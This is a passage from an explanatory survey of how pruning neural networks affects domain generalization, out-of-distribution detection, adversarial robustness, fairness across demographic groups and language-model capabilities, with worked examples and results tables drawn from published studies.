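A shift can also be a change of style or place. PACS, a common test of this, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. Researchers train a network on three of these domains and test it on the fourth, a setup called domain generalization.

Sazdar, Tavassolipour and Hosseini (2026), in *Domain-Aware Pruning*, designed a pruning method for this purpose. It freezes the weights of a trained ResNet-50 and learns a number λ for each weight, where a higher λ makes the weight more likely to stay. It also computes each weight's gradient separately for every training domain. If the gradients have the same sign, the domains agree on which way the weight should move. If they differ, the weight may be serving one domain at the expense of another. The method measures this disagreement as

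S = −(average over pairs of domains m, n of sign(g_m) × sign(g_n))

and keeps the weight if λ − αS is above zero, where α sets the influence of the score. With three domains and gradient signs of +, + and −, the products are 1, −1 and −1, so S is ⅓ and the weight becomes a little more likely to go.

Here is the accuracy on unseen domains, averaged over the choice of domain left out:

| Test | Original | 20% removed | 40% removed | 80% removed |
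|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 85.7% | 85.8% | 87.8% | 86.0% |
| OfficeHome | 67.7% | 69.0% | 69.9% | 62.3% |
| DomainNet | 43.6% | 44.5% | 43.9% | 43.5% |
| VLCS | 77.4% | 77.2% | 76.8% | 72.8% |
| TerraIncognita | 54.2% | 53.2% | 51.1% | 46.4% |

Across all five tests, removing 40% of the weights raised the average from 65.7% to 65.9%. Scores rose on the three tests that mix photographs with drawings or other artwork, and fell on VLCS, which combines four collections of photographs, and TerraIncognita, which uses images from wildlife cameras in four locations. Five tests are too few to establish this pattern, but it would make sense if pruning mainly removed a reliance on style. The paper's text describes the lightly pruned network as the best of all on TerraIncognita, but in its results the unpruned network scores a point higher.

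An engineer would also have to decide how much to prune without seeing the new domain. Accuracy on the training domains stayed nearly perfect throughout pruning, so it could not show when to stop. When Sazdar and colleagues used those domains to choose the amount, the procedure removed an average of 63% to 79% of the weights, depending on the test. Accuracy on unseen domains averaged about 63.2%, roughly 2.5 points below the original. The method also removes individual weights, so it doesn't speed up the network on ordinary hardware.

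### Recognising unknown inputs

Pruning can help a network flag inputs from outside its categories. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Parameter and Neuron Pruning for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, start from a quantity called the energy, which they compute from the logits:

E = −log Σ_j exp(z_j)

A familiar image usually produces at least one large logit, and therefore a low energy. Engineers set a cutoff that accepts 95% of familiar images, then measure the false-positive rate, which is the share of unfamiliar images that are also accepted. Unfamiliar images often produce large logits too, which makes this rate high.

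Chen and colleagues score each connection in the last layer by the average size of the energy's gradient with respect to its weight. In that layer, each category's logit is a weighted sum of the neurons' outputs h_i plus a constant, so the gradient for the connection from neuron i to category j works out as

∂E/∂w_ij = −p_j h_i

where p_j is the category's probability. A connection therefore scores close to zero if its neuron is quiet whenever its category is likely. The connection from a neuron that responds to wheels to the category "goldfinch" might be one example. It hardly matters on familiar images, but a strange image that sets off both bird and wheel neurons could use it to push the goldfinch logit up. Chen and colleagues argue that the connections with the least effect on training images have more effect on unfamiliar ones, and their measurements support this. Removing such connections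 should then lower the logits of unfamiliar images more.

They also remove a small share of the most sensitive connections, on the theory that a few weights with outsized influence make a network generalise badly. The Taylor criterion would keep many of these connections, because it favours weights with large gradients. Each neuron's score is the average of its connections' scores.

In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, pruning both connections and neurons cut the false-positive rate from 58.41% to 25.93%, averaged over four sets of unfamiliar images. In ViT-B/16, an image classifier built from attention layers, the rate fell from 32.09% to 25.19%. The search for pruning thresholds used 50,000 images of other unknown categories, which a developer might not have.

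Removing the most sensitive 1% of last-layer connections lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.13% to 71.60%. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest keeping the original last layer for classification and using the pruned one only to detect unknown inputs, so the method does not make the network smaller in practice. Removing the least sensitive 40% lowered accuracy only to 75.06%. These experiments did not test whether pruning the whole network to save computation would improve or worsen detection.

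### Does pruning act as regularization?

A common explanation for these gains is that pruning acts as regularization, meaning that it stops a network from fitting accidental patterns in its training data. A network with fewer weights has less capacity to store such patterns. Sazdar and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both offer versions of this explanation.

Liebenwein and colleagues also use regularisation to explain why pruning can reduce robustness. In their view, ordinary training steers networks towards solutions that generalise well, especially when they have more weights. They argue that pruning weakens this effect and that training on corrupted images compensates for this. Both accounts could be true of different networks, but then regularisation alone can't predict whether pruning will help.

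Some evidence supports the idea that pruning regularizes. If so, pruning should help less when the original training was already well regularized. Sazdar and colleagues pruned networks trained with CORAL and MIRO, two methods designed for new domains. MIRO limits how far the network moves from its general-purpose starting point, so it should leave less for pruning to correct. On OfficeHome, removing 60% of the weights raised accuracy from 65.4% to 68.7% with CORAL but lowered it from 71.7% to 70.0% with MIRO.

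But removing weights does not by itself improve accuracy on unseen domains. On PACS, removing the smallest 40% of weights left that accuracy at 84.3%, against 84.4% for the unpruned network in that comparison. Taylor pruning of the same share lowered it to 72.7%, while the learned selection raised it to 87.8%. The comparison is uneven because learning which weights to keep is itself a form of training, while the two simpler methods included no retraining and the unpruned network had no matching extra training. When Sazdar and colleagues switched off the score for disagreement between domains, results hardly changed at low pruning levels, so the gains from light pruning probably don't depend on finding domain-specific weights.

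Another version of the explanation is that pruning makes a network smoother, so small changes in the pixels change its output less. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues measured this with the Jacobian norm, the overall sensitivity of the outputs to small changes in the pixels. The norm rarely predicted accuracy on corrupted images. Smoother networks did better mainly on medium-frequency damage such as blur, and only for methods that repeatedly prune a network and return it to an earlier stage of training. None of their measures explained most of the differences in accuracy on noisy images.

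The pruned ResNet-20 could handle many corruptions once its training included similar ones, so a shortage of weights does not explain the losses either. It is still unclear why, under ordinary training, corruption lowered VGG16's prune potential by 17 points and WRN16-8's by only two, when both could lose 98% of their weights without performing worse on clean images.

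## Does pruning help or hurt resistance to adversarial inputs?

Pruning can help or hurt resistance to adversarial inputs. Ordinary training gives an image classifier almost no resistance to strong attacks, so pruning can't reduce it much further. A classifier trained to resist attacks can usually lose many weights with little harm, but heavy pruning often lowers its resistance faster than its accuracy on ordinary inputs.

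For an image classifier, an adversarial input is typically a photograph that someone has altered to cause an error, with pixel changes too small for a person to notice. Unlike fog or sensor noise, an attacker chooses the changes that do the most harm to a specific network. On CIFAR-10, researchers usually let each colour value, which runs from 0 to 255, change by at most 8. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly after software has searched for the most harmful change within that limit.

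In *HYDRA* (Sehwag, Wang and colleagues, 2020), a VGG16 with ordinary training classified 95.0% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, but its robust accuracy was 0%. The standard remedy is adversarial training, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, describe as a minimization over the worst small change to each input:

min_w average over (x, y) of [ max_δ L(w, x + δ, y) ]

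The inner step searches for the allowed change δ that most raises the loss L on image x with label y. The outer step adjusts the weights w to lower the loss on the altered images. The quantity in brackets, averaged over the images, is the robust loss. One network trained this way correctly classified 87.3% of clean CIFAR-10 images and 45.8% of images altered by the strongest attack that Mądry and colleagues tried.

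### Fewer weaknesses or too little capacity

Pruning could make a network more resistant to adversarial inputs. Small pixel changes do harm by adding up as they pass through the weights, so a network with fewer weights may give an attacker fewer directions to exploit. *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reviews theoretical work that links sparse weights to robustness.

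Pruning could instead hurt robustness because it reduces a network's capacity. A robust classifier has to separate small boxes around the training images of different classes, not just the images themselves, which can require a much more complicated boundary. *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2019) proves that fitting examples robustly takes more capacity than fitting them normally. Mądry and colleagues also found that small networks gave the same answer to every image after adversarial training, although ordinary training would have made them accurate.

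### Starting large and ending small

*Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports experiments suggesting that some of this capacity is needed only during training. The smallest network tested on handwritten digits had two filters in its first layer and four in its second. After direct adversarial training, its clean and robust accuracy were both 11.35%, the same as if it had answered "1" every time.

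They then started with a network eight times as wide and pruned its filters during adversarial training. At each step, a penalty pulled the weights towards a version with only the permitted number of filters. The final network had the same two and four filters, but reached 97.31% clean accuracy and 92.16% robust accuracy. The small network could therefore be robust, but training it at that size from the start almost never found the right weights, even with seven initialization methods.

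The advantage was smaller on CIFAR-10. These are the clean and robust accuracies of ResNet-18 and narrower versions of it:

| Width of each layer | Adversarial training at this width | Pruned from full width |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 82.7%, 49.3% | – |
| One half | 77.3%, 47.3% | 81.8%, 48.0% |
| One quarter | 77.4%, 45.0% | 78.9%, 47.2% |
| One eighth | 71.2%, 42.5% | 71.8%, 42.9% |
| One sixteenth | 57.2%, 34.4% | 64.2%, 38.0% |

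Pruning beat direct training at every width, though by less than a point at one-eighth width. It did not preserve the full network's robustness. Of the three kinds of pruning that Ye and colleagues tried, removing individual weights did best and removing whole filters did worst.

### Scoring weights by the robust loss

Ye and colleagues still removed the filters with the smallest weights. An alternative is to use the robust loss to decide what to remove. For the Taylor criterion, this means replacing the ordinary gradient with the gradient on the altered image. If δ* is the worst allowed change, the score of a weight w_m becomes

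I_m = (w_m × ∂L(w, x + δ*, y)/∂w_m)²

By Danskin's theorem, the gradient of a maximum is the gradient at the point where the maximum occurs, so the formula can ignore how δ* shifts with the weights. Real networks don't quite meet the theorem's conditions, as Mądry and colleagues note, because their functions have kinks and the search finds δ* only approximately, but training with these gradients still works.

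The change can reverse a ranking. Suppose a two-class network multiplies two features by their weights and adds the results to get z, the logit gap in favour of the correct answer. The probability of that answer is p = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), and the product of gradient and weight has size (1 − p) × weight × feature. An attacker can lower each feature by 0.05:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1 | 6 |
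| Feature, before and after the attack | 0.5 → 0.45 | 0.1 → 0.05 |
| Score from the ordinary loss | 0.016 | 0.022 |
| Score from the robust loss | 0.021 | 0.009 |

Pruning by the ordinary score removes A, as would pruning by weight size. The gap is then 0.6 on the clean image but only 0.3 under attack, because B's large weight makes it useful on clean images and easy to exploit. Pruning by the robust score removes B instead, and the gap is 0.5 on the clean image and 0.45 under attack.

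HYDRA learns its scores over many steps. It freezes the weights and gives each one a score that is initially proportional to its size. At every step, the network uses only the weights with the highest scores, and each score then changes in proportion to

−w_m × ∂L_robust/∂w_m

This is the same product as in the Taylor criterion, but it keeps its sign and accumulates. A weight's score goes up if removing the weight would raise the robust loss. After 20 passes through the data, HYDRA deletes the low-scoring weights and uses adversarial training to recover performance.

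Sehwag and colleagues removed 99% of the weights of an adversarially trained VGG16, which originally had a robust accuracy of 51.9%. Their pruning method, HYDRA, left it with 41.7%, compared with 34.1% for removing the smallest weights. With 90% of the weights removed, the two methods differed by only 1.8 points. HYDRA was much less successful with whole filters. Removing half of them cut robust accuracy to 38.0%. Removing 90% cut it to 16.7%, and clean accuracy was hardly any higher.

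Choosing which weights to remove can by itself make a network more robust to adversarial inputs. Sehwag and colleagues took a normally trained VGG16 with 0% robust accuracy and removed half of its weights, using the robust loss to choose which ones. They left the rest unchanged, and robust accuracy rose to 43.5%, so choosing weights this way is evidently a form of adversarial training.

### Making the choice more stable

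Small changes in the scores can swap which weights fall above and below the cutoff. Piras, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *S2AP*, try to make the choice less sensitive to this. Their method looks for a small change z to the scores s that raises the robust loss, then updates the scores to lower the loss at that point:

min_s max_z L_robust(w ⊙ M(s + z))

Here M keeps the highest-scoring weights and sets the rest to zero, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and a limit on z keeps it small relative to the scores in each layer. S2AP adds to existing methods, and the experiments mainly combined it with HYDRA and with HARP, a related method that also learns how much to remove from each layer.

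In the structured experiment, S2AP removed whole channels from networks trained on CIFAR-10. These are the robust accuracies without and with S2AP:

| Network and method | 4 times fewer operations | 15 times fewer operations |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, HARP | 49.6% → 50.4% | 48.3% → 48.6% |
| ResNet-18, HYDRA | 49.3% → 50.9% | 38.7% → 39.8% |
| VGG16, HARP | 47.4% → 48.2% | 37.4% → 37.2% |
| VGG16, HYDRA | 47.0% → 47.3% | 33.2% → 34.5% |

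The unpruned networks scored 49.4% (ResNet-18) and 45.1% (VGG16), so cutting the computation to a quarter caused essentially no loss of robustness, even without S2AP. At the higher pruning level, choosing HARP over HYDRA changed ResNet-18's score by about nine points, far more than adding S2AP did.

When individual weights were pruned, S2AP raised robust accuracy in 43 of 48 comparisons across two datasets, usually by a point or two at most. Three of the five losses were under 0.3 points. The other two came from a wide ResNet trained on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. On that network, S2AP lowered HARP's robust accuracy from 34.7% to 31.0% with 90% of weights removed, and HYDRA's from 44.0% to 38.9% with 95% removed, but it raised HYDRA's from 31.2% to 42.4% with 99% removed. HYDRA's results without S2AP jumped up and down on this network as pruning increased, so none of these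 large differences is very convincing.

The small gains also need some caution because Piras and colleagues chose the limit on z based on robust accuracy and used a similar technique in recovery training that the comparison networks did not get. But S2AP also did better in 39 of the 48 comparisons before recovery training, so the selection itself probably helps. S2AP made pruning take 6% to 23% longer.

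### Weights lost to hardware faults

A network on a chip can also lose weights by accident, when a defect or wear fixes them at zero. These stuck-at-zero faults amount to random unstructured pruning with no recovery training. In *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, Dangarikar and Merkel (2026) simulated such faults in a small digit classifier. They removed up to 80% of its smallest weights, retrained it, and then set a growing share of the remaining weights to zero.

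These are the results for adversarially trained networks, with the standard deviation over five runs:

| Weights pruned | Robust accuracy, no faults | Clean accuracy, 40% faults | Robust accuracy, 40% faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91.2% | 70.4% ± 31.1 | 60.5% ± 29.5 |
| 20% | 92.3% | 80.9% ± 13.8 | 71.1% ± 10.6 |
| 40% | 91.3% | 93.6% ± 1.4 | 81.1% ± 4.7 |
| 60% | 92.3% | 89.1% ± 7.0 | 79.0% ± 7.4 |
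| 80% | 89.6% | 72.4% ± 17.0 | 54.8% ± 17.8 |

Without faults, pruning made little difference. With 40% faults, moderately pruned networks did best on average, but the results varied too much across the five runs to establish a benefit. Still, pruning did not clearly make the networks more fragile, which is surprising because a network that has lost 80% of its weights to pruning and 40% of the rest to faults has only 12% left.

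Adversarial training seemed to make networks more sensitive to faults. Adversarially trained networks began to lose clean accuracy at lower fault rates than ordinary networks did, and the gap was clear above 20% faults. Dangarikar and Merkel suggest that faults push the carefully placed decision boundary back towards the images, but they did not test this.

The experiment also shows how much it matters to choose which weights to remove and to retrain afterwards. Robust accuracy was 89.6% after pruning 80% of the weights, but only 11.3%, about the level of guessing, when an unpruned network lost 80% of its weights to faults.

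### Why the findings conflict

Some studies report that pruning improves robustness without adversarial training. Dangarikar and Merkel cite one in which structured pruning rivalled adversarial training. However, Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Pruning*, point out that that study used only a simple one-step attack, which can miss harmful input changes that a longer search would find. When Ye and colleagues tested ResNets with a stronger attack, networks of every width had 0% robust accuracy after ordinary training, so having fewer filters did not protect them.

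Sazdar and colleagues also found that a network with 80% of its weights removed by their method for unfamiliar domains outperformed the unpruned one at nearly every attack strength on PACS and OfficeHome. They suggest that weights specific to one domain may also be easy to attack, although they accept that being domain-specific and being easy to attack are different properties. The method's extra training may explain part of the benefit, as it may for their gains on unfamiliar domains.

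Pruning can also improve resistance to attack when combined with robust training. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) cites sparse networks that outperformed the originals under attack with up to about 96% of their weights removed. The method used adversarial training both to find the sparse networks and to train them. HYDRA raised a wide ResNet's robust accuracy on SVHN from 60.1% to 62.8% while removing 90% of its weights.

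How much a robust network can be pruned without losing robust accuracy also depends on the task. In the S2AP experiments, HARP removed 90% of ResNet-18's weights on CIFAR-10 with no loss of robust accuracy. Removing the same share of ResNet-50's weights on ImageNet lowered robust accuracy by about 13 points, from 36.8% to 24.1%, but clean accuracy by only 5.

Weak tests make many of these methods look better than they are. Piras and colleagues surveyed 26 robust pruning methods in 2024 and found that 17 had no results from AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. When they retested some of the methods with it, robust accuracy was 1.7 to 6.4 points lower than in the original papers. AutoAttack lowered HYDRA's results by just under four points both before and after pruning, so pruned networks are not necessarily worse affected.

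In the benchmark, methods that removed whole filters from ResNet-18 also differed widely. TwinRep, which prunes during adversarial training, had a robust accuracy of 45.6% with half of the network removed and 44.3% with 90% removed. Over the same range, the robust accuracy of PwoA, which prunes after adversarial training and uses distillation to recover performance, fell from 44.8% to 28.6%. With 75% removed, PwoA's clean accuracy was 81.8%, slightly above the unpruned network's 81.3%, but its robust accuracy had dropped from 49.5% to 37.9%. An engineer who needs resistance to attacks therefore has to train for it and measure it again after pruning, because robust accuracy can fall even when clean accuracy does not.

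## Do the new errors fall on particular groups and rare cases?

The new errors often fall on particular groups and rare cases, but not always. Images whose predicted labels change after pruning tend to be ones that unpruned networks also get wrong, and people and objects with few training examples are overrepresented among them. Heavier pruning usually makes this worse. Whether a particular group loses more than others can also depend on how researchers count the errors.

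### Images that pruned networks label differently

Two networks trained in the same way from different random starting weights will disagree on some images, so comparing one pruned network with one unpruned network can't show which changes come from pruning. For *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) therefore trained 30 networks without pruning and 30 at each of several pruning levels, zeroing the smallest weights during training. They call an image a pruning identified exemplar if the most common label among the 30 pruned networks at a given level differs from the most common label among the 30 unpruned ones. The definition doesn't depend on the correct label, so some exemplars are images that pruned networks get right more often than unpruned ones.

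These are their results on ImageNet's 50,000 test images:

| Compression | Accuracy | Categories with a significant change relative to overall accuracy | Exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – | – |
| 16-bit weights | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit fixed-point | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |
| 30% of weights removed | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% removed | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% removed | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
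| 90% removed | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |

Rounding weights to 16 bits barely changes a network, yet it produced more exemplars than removing 30% of the weights, so much of the exemplar count at light compression is probably noise. Much of the category count is probably noise too, since about 50 of the 1,000 categories would pass a 5% significance test by chance. At 90% pruning, both counts are far too high for chance to explain.

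An unpruned network classified only 39.8% of exemplars correctly, compared with 76.8% of all test images. This gap partly results from how exemplars are defined, because the networks' most common label for an image changes most easily when they already disagree about it.

Hooker and colleagues also asked 85 people to describe 1,230 images without telling them which were exemplars. Labelling the image required telling apart similar categories, such as two kinds of crab, for 43.6% of exemplars and 8.9% of the other images. Several objects appeared in 59.2% of exemplars and 39.5% of the others, and the official label was wrong or inadequate for 20.1% of exemplars and 8.9% of the others. Many exemplars are therefore ambiguous, and a changed answer on a mislabelled image does little harm.

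### Blond men and blond women

The harm is easier to judge when the images show people. Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, trained ResNet-18 networks to decide whether a celebrity in a photograph is blond. The photographs come from CelebA, a collection with labels for 40 attributes. Blond women make up 14% of the training images and blond men only 0.85%. Removing 95% of the weights lowered overall accuracy from 94.73% to 93.39%. The published relative changes imply roughly these error rates:

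| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Share of non-blond people labelled blond | 0.93% → 1.39% (up 50%) | 4.12% → 4.38% (up 6%) |
| Share of blond people missed | 62.7% → 67.9% (up 8%) | 19.1% → 26.8% (up 40%) |
| All errors | 2.37% → 2.95% (up 24%) | 7.15% → 8.91% (up 25%) |

Hooker and colleagues emphasise the first row, in which men's errors rose far more steeply than women's. In the second row, women's errors rose more steeply, and total errors rose by almost the same proportion for both. Blond men were the rarest case, but the unpruned networks already missed most of them, so their accuracy had less room to fall. In this experiment, pruning spread errors unevenly, but which group appears worst affected depends on the kind of error.

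### Why a small group can lose more

Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, explain the uneven losses by writing the Taylor expansion separately for each group. If pruning changes the weights by δ, the loss of group a rises by at most about

‖g_a‖ ‖δ‖ + ½ λ_a ‖δ‖²

Here ‖g_a‖ is the size of the gradient computed on that group alone, ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, and λ_a is the group's largest curvature in any direction. Training brings the average gradient over all examples close to zero, but not each group's gradient. With two groups, the gradients have to cancel after weighting by group size, so a group with 10% of the examples has a gradient nine times as large as the other group's.

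Suppose pruning removes a weight of 0.5:

| | Group A (90% of examples) | Group B (10%) | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient g | 0.2 | −1.8 | 0 |
| Curvature h | 0.4 | 2 | 0.56 |
| Effect of the slope, −g × 0.5 | −0.10 | +0.90 | 0 |
| Effect of the curvature, ½ × h × 0.5² | +0.05 | +0.25 | +0.07 |
| Change in loss | −0.05 | +1.15 | +0.07 |

The average loss barely changes, and group A does slightly better. But if the network originally gave the correct answer a probability of 0.9 for everyone, it falls to about 0.28 for group B. A Taylor score based on the average gradient would be zero, so this weight would be among the first removed, like the channel that mattered on one input in a hundred.

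The bound uses only the size of the gradient, but the sign also matters. If the weight were −0.5, removing it would lower group B's loss by 0.65 and raise group A's by 0.15, for the same average change. A large gradient therefore means that pruning changes a group's loss more, in either direction, and these changes may partly cancel over thousands of removed weights. Curvature is a more consistent source of harm because it is usually positive, so its effects add up. Tran and colleagues link it to p(1 − p), where p is the network's output probability in a two-class problem. This value is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when p is 0.99, so groups with many close decisions are at greater risk of harm.

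In their experiments, a ResNet-18 classified photographs of faces by ethnicity. As pruning increased, accuracy held steady or rose for the largest group, labelled White (42% of the images), but fell sharply for the smallest, labelled Others (7%). However, these groups were also the classes the network had to predict, so a damaged network that simply chose the most common class more often would produce the same pattern.

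In another experiment, they separate the two by predicting ethnicity and comparing age groups. The gap between the best- and worst-served age groups shrank from 17.9 points with 30% of the weights removed to 13.4 points with 90% removed, even though they did not try to make the network fairer.

To reduce the gaps between groups, Tran and colleagues retrain with a penalty that pushes every group's loss towards the average. After 90% pruning, this cut the age gap from 13.4 points to 5 but lowered overall accuracy from 55.9% to 47.2%. After 70% pruning, it slightly widened the gap. The method also requires a group label for each training example.

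### When vision models show the effect

Longer training and a better choice of which weights to remove can delay the problem until more of the network is pruned. Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023), in *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, trained ResNet-18 to predict all 40 CelebA attributes jointly. They removed the smallest weights across the whole network, whereas Hooker and colleagues pruned each layer separately. Accuracy rose from 90.4% for the unpruned network to 91.5% with 99% of the weights removed.

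Their main measure is bias amplification. Suppose men make up 60% of the people with big noses in the test photographs, but 65% of the people the network labels as having them. Bias amplification is then 0.05. Bias amplification rose only slightly up to 90–95% pruning and more steeply after that, even though accuracy stayed high.

At 99.5% pruning, the share of uncertain predictions roughly doubled. The networks also predicted the rarer value of an attribute only 81% as often as it occurred, down from 90% before pruning. Yet expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.054 to 0.013, so good confidence calibration did not prevent stereotyped errors.

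In networks trained on a single attribute, bias amplification was already high before pruning and hardly changed with it. For "oval face", it was about 0.15 between men and women, compared with 0.04 in the unpruned network trained on all attributes. Learning many attributes together seems to reduce a network's reliance on gender, and extreme pruning removes that advantage.

Two countermeasures reduced bias amplification without requiring anyone's group to be known. The first adjusts the cutoff for each attribute so that the network predicts the attribute as often as it occurs in a validation set. This nearly eliminated bias amplification at up to 90% pruning. The second has people label the cases on which the unpruned network is least certain. At 99.5% pruning, correcting 5% of the cases this way reduced average bias amplification by 23%, and correcting 10% reduced it by 35%.

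### Speech recognition with fewer layers

All of these image experiments removed individual weights. Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026), in *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, tested structured pruning on a system that transcribes speech. It connects the audio layers of OpenAI's Whisper to a language model through a small adapter. They removed some of the 32 audio layers, starting from the top and taking two at a time, and retrained the adapter after each cut. These are the word error rates, roughly the share of words transcribed wrongly, for the groups with the highest and lowest rates after eight removals:

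| Layers removed | All speakers | Black speakers | Asian speakers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.6% | 27.2% | 13.7% | 13.5 points |
| 2 | 21.1% | 28.1% | 13.1% | 15.0 points |
| 8 | 37.6% | 51.0% | 26.5% | 24.5 points |

After the first cut, the overall error rate fell while the rate for Black speakers rose. The rise was statistically significant, but the test only accounts for chance in the choice of recordings. Kolluri and colleagues trained each version once, so chance variation in retraining the adapter could explain a difference of 0.9 points. The gap between the groups later widened much more, although error rates nearly doubled for both groups and their ratio barely changed, from 1.99 to 1.92.

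On a second set of recordings, they conclude that pruning did not clearly amplify differences between accents, because the ratio of error rates between Indian or South Asian speakers and US speakers stayed near 1.4. But the gap also widened, from 4.7 to 7.0 points, and a user who has to correct the transcript will notice the extra wrong words more than the ratio. The two sets of recordings therefore agree better than the conclusions suggest.

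Recovery training of the language model with LoRA helped every group, but not equally. With ten layers removed, it lowered the error rate by 8.0 points for Asian speakers and 3.3 points for Black speakers.

### Social bias in compressed language models

Researchers often measure whether language models' answers rely on stereotypes. *Debias-SparseGPT* (2026) gives the example of a question that says only that Susie and Charles are taking a driving test and asks who is likely to fail. The right answer is "Not stated". BBQ, a widely used test, contains thousands of such questions.

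Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, compared 50 quantized models with their ten originals on 13 datasets. Even where the total bias score had not changed significantly, 13% to 14% of responses flipped on BBQ and a word-association test. On a set of conversations, 21% flipped between biased and unbiased. The 21% may be too high, because another model graded those free-form replies, and it labelled replies as biased too often on two other free-form datasets. As with other flips, uncertain answers were the most likely to change.

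The changes also differed between groups in ways the totals did not show. On average across all the models, biased responses on BBQ fell by 1.1% for questions about short people and rose by 1.6% for questions about men. In quantized versions of Qwen 2.5 14B, they fell by 10.3% and rose by 7%, respectively. Larger models were no more stable than smaller ones, but rounding to 8 bits significantly changed about 2% of the total bias scores, compared with 9% to 13% for the 4-bit methods.

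Pruning can also change the total. Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, removed individual weights from three chat models and gave them 12,148 BBQ questions. One of their methods, Wanda, keeps weights that are large and receive strong inputs. Removing half the weights of Mistral 7B this way raised perplexity by only 3.5%, but the share of stereotyped answers rose from 28.2% to 51.9%. That share barely changed in the other two models, at 6.5% for Gemma-2 9B and 14.4% for Phi-3.5-mini. *Less Is More?* (2025), which tested pruned models on summarising opinions, also found that fairness could fall while performance was maintained. In its tests, the choice of pruning method mattered more than the choice of data used to score the weights.

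### Prejudice or incoherence?

A badly damaged model may pick answers at random, which can look like prejudice on a bias test. With three options, a model that guesses gives the stereotyped answer a third of the time, more often than any of Rath and Maliakkal's original models did. *Debias-SparseGPT* counts every answer other than "Not stated" as biased, so a model that guesses would get a bias score of about 0.67 out of 1.

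Rath and Maliakkal's figures allow a check. Here are the answers before and after Wanda removed 70% of the weights, with the last two columns worked out from the published shares:

| Model | Stereotyped | "Unknown" | The other person | Stereotyped share of answers that name someone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B | 6.5% → 33.2% | 92.9% → 33.7% | 0.6% → 33.1% | 92% → 50% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.2% → 40.5% | 60.5% → 26.5% | 11.3% → 33.0% | 71% → 55% |
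| Phi-3.5-mini | 14.9% → 38.1% | 79.8% → 27.0% | 5.3% → 34.9% | 74% → 52% |

Gemma's answers look like random guessing, and the other two models' answers favour the stereotype only slightly. All three models have mostly lost the ability to decline to guess. This is a fault, but it isn't evidence of stronger prejudice.

Rath and Maliakkal also report that 47% to 59% of questions with no stereotyped answers before this pruning had at least one across five attempts afterwards. A model that guessed at random on each attempt would give 87%, and one that repeated a single random guess would give 33%, so incoherence alone could account for this too. Their comparison with the 21% flip rate under quantization is also uneven, because Hua and colleagues compared only one response per question from each model.

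Random guessing does not explain the results for Mistral at 50% pruning. Its perplexity had barely changed, and its share of stereotyped answers was well above the one third expected by chance in all five categories, reaching 61.7% for age.

Damage from pruning can also make a model look fairer. *Gender Biases and Where to Find Them* (2022) found that among pruned language models, those that performed better on language tasks showed more gender bias. A low bias score is therefore weak evidence of fairness unless the model still performs well on those tasks.

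### Pruning to reduce bias

Some researchers have tried to remove bias by pruning the units that contribute to it. *Fairness-Aware Structured Pruning in Transformers* (2023) does this with attention heads and notes that the same technique could increase bias by removing heads that counteract it.

In *Fairness Pruning*, Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026) looked for feed-forward channels whose activity changed most when they replaced, say, "Christian" with "Muslim" in a prompt. Switching off at most 40 of these channels in Llama-3.2-1B preserved 99.49% of its average performance on reasoning and knowledge tests, but bias rose in some cases and fell in others. Their score measured the size of a channel's response but not its direction, so it selected both channels that pushed towards stereotypes and channels that pushed against them.

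## What does a language model lose when layers, heads or channels are removed?

Pruning a language model usually harms arithmetic and precisely formatted output most. A model without a quarter of its layers can still do fairly well on multiple-choice tests but fail at simple sums. Removing attention heads or feed-forward channels can do similar damage, and the rule for choosing what to remove seems to matter at least as much as whether it is a layer, head or channel.

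### Removing the layers that change least

Each layer, also called a block, adds something to the hidden state, the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model. If X_i is the hidden state entering layer i and f_i is what the layer adds, the next layer receives

X_{i+1} = X_i + f_i

Deleting layer i removes f_i, so the next layer receives X_i unchanged. X_i is still the right length for that layer, so the model runs without further modification.

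Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, remove the layers that change the direction of the hidden state least. Their score, block influence, is

BI_i = 1 − average over tokens of (X_i · X_{i+1}) / (‖X_i‖ ‖X_{i+1}‖)

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two lists point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A layer that never changes the direction of the hidden state therefore scores 0. Computing the scores takes one pass through some unlabelled text and no gradients.

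A layer that only slightly changes the hidden state's direction can still matter, because block influence does not measure how later layers use the change. Suppose layer A changes a hidden state from (10, 0, 0) to (10, 0.5, 0), and layer B then adds 3 to the third number. Block influence is about 0.001 for A and 0.042 for B. But if the model gives the right answer only when the second number is above 0.25, and ignores the third, removing A makes the answer wrong, while removing B does not affect it. *Output-Aware Block Influence* (2026) proposes scores that estimate how much each layer's addition affects the model's output.

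Averaging the scores can also hide a layer's importance, as it can with the Taylor criterion. Men and colleagues computed their scores on books, where a layer that acts strongly only on digits or brackets would hardly raise the average. *SimDiff* (2026) reports that choosing layers by cosine similarity alone can make some models collapse.

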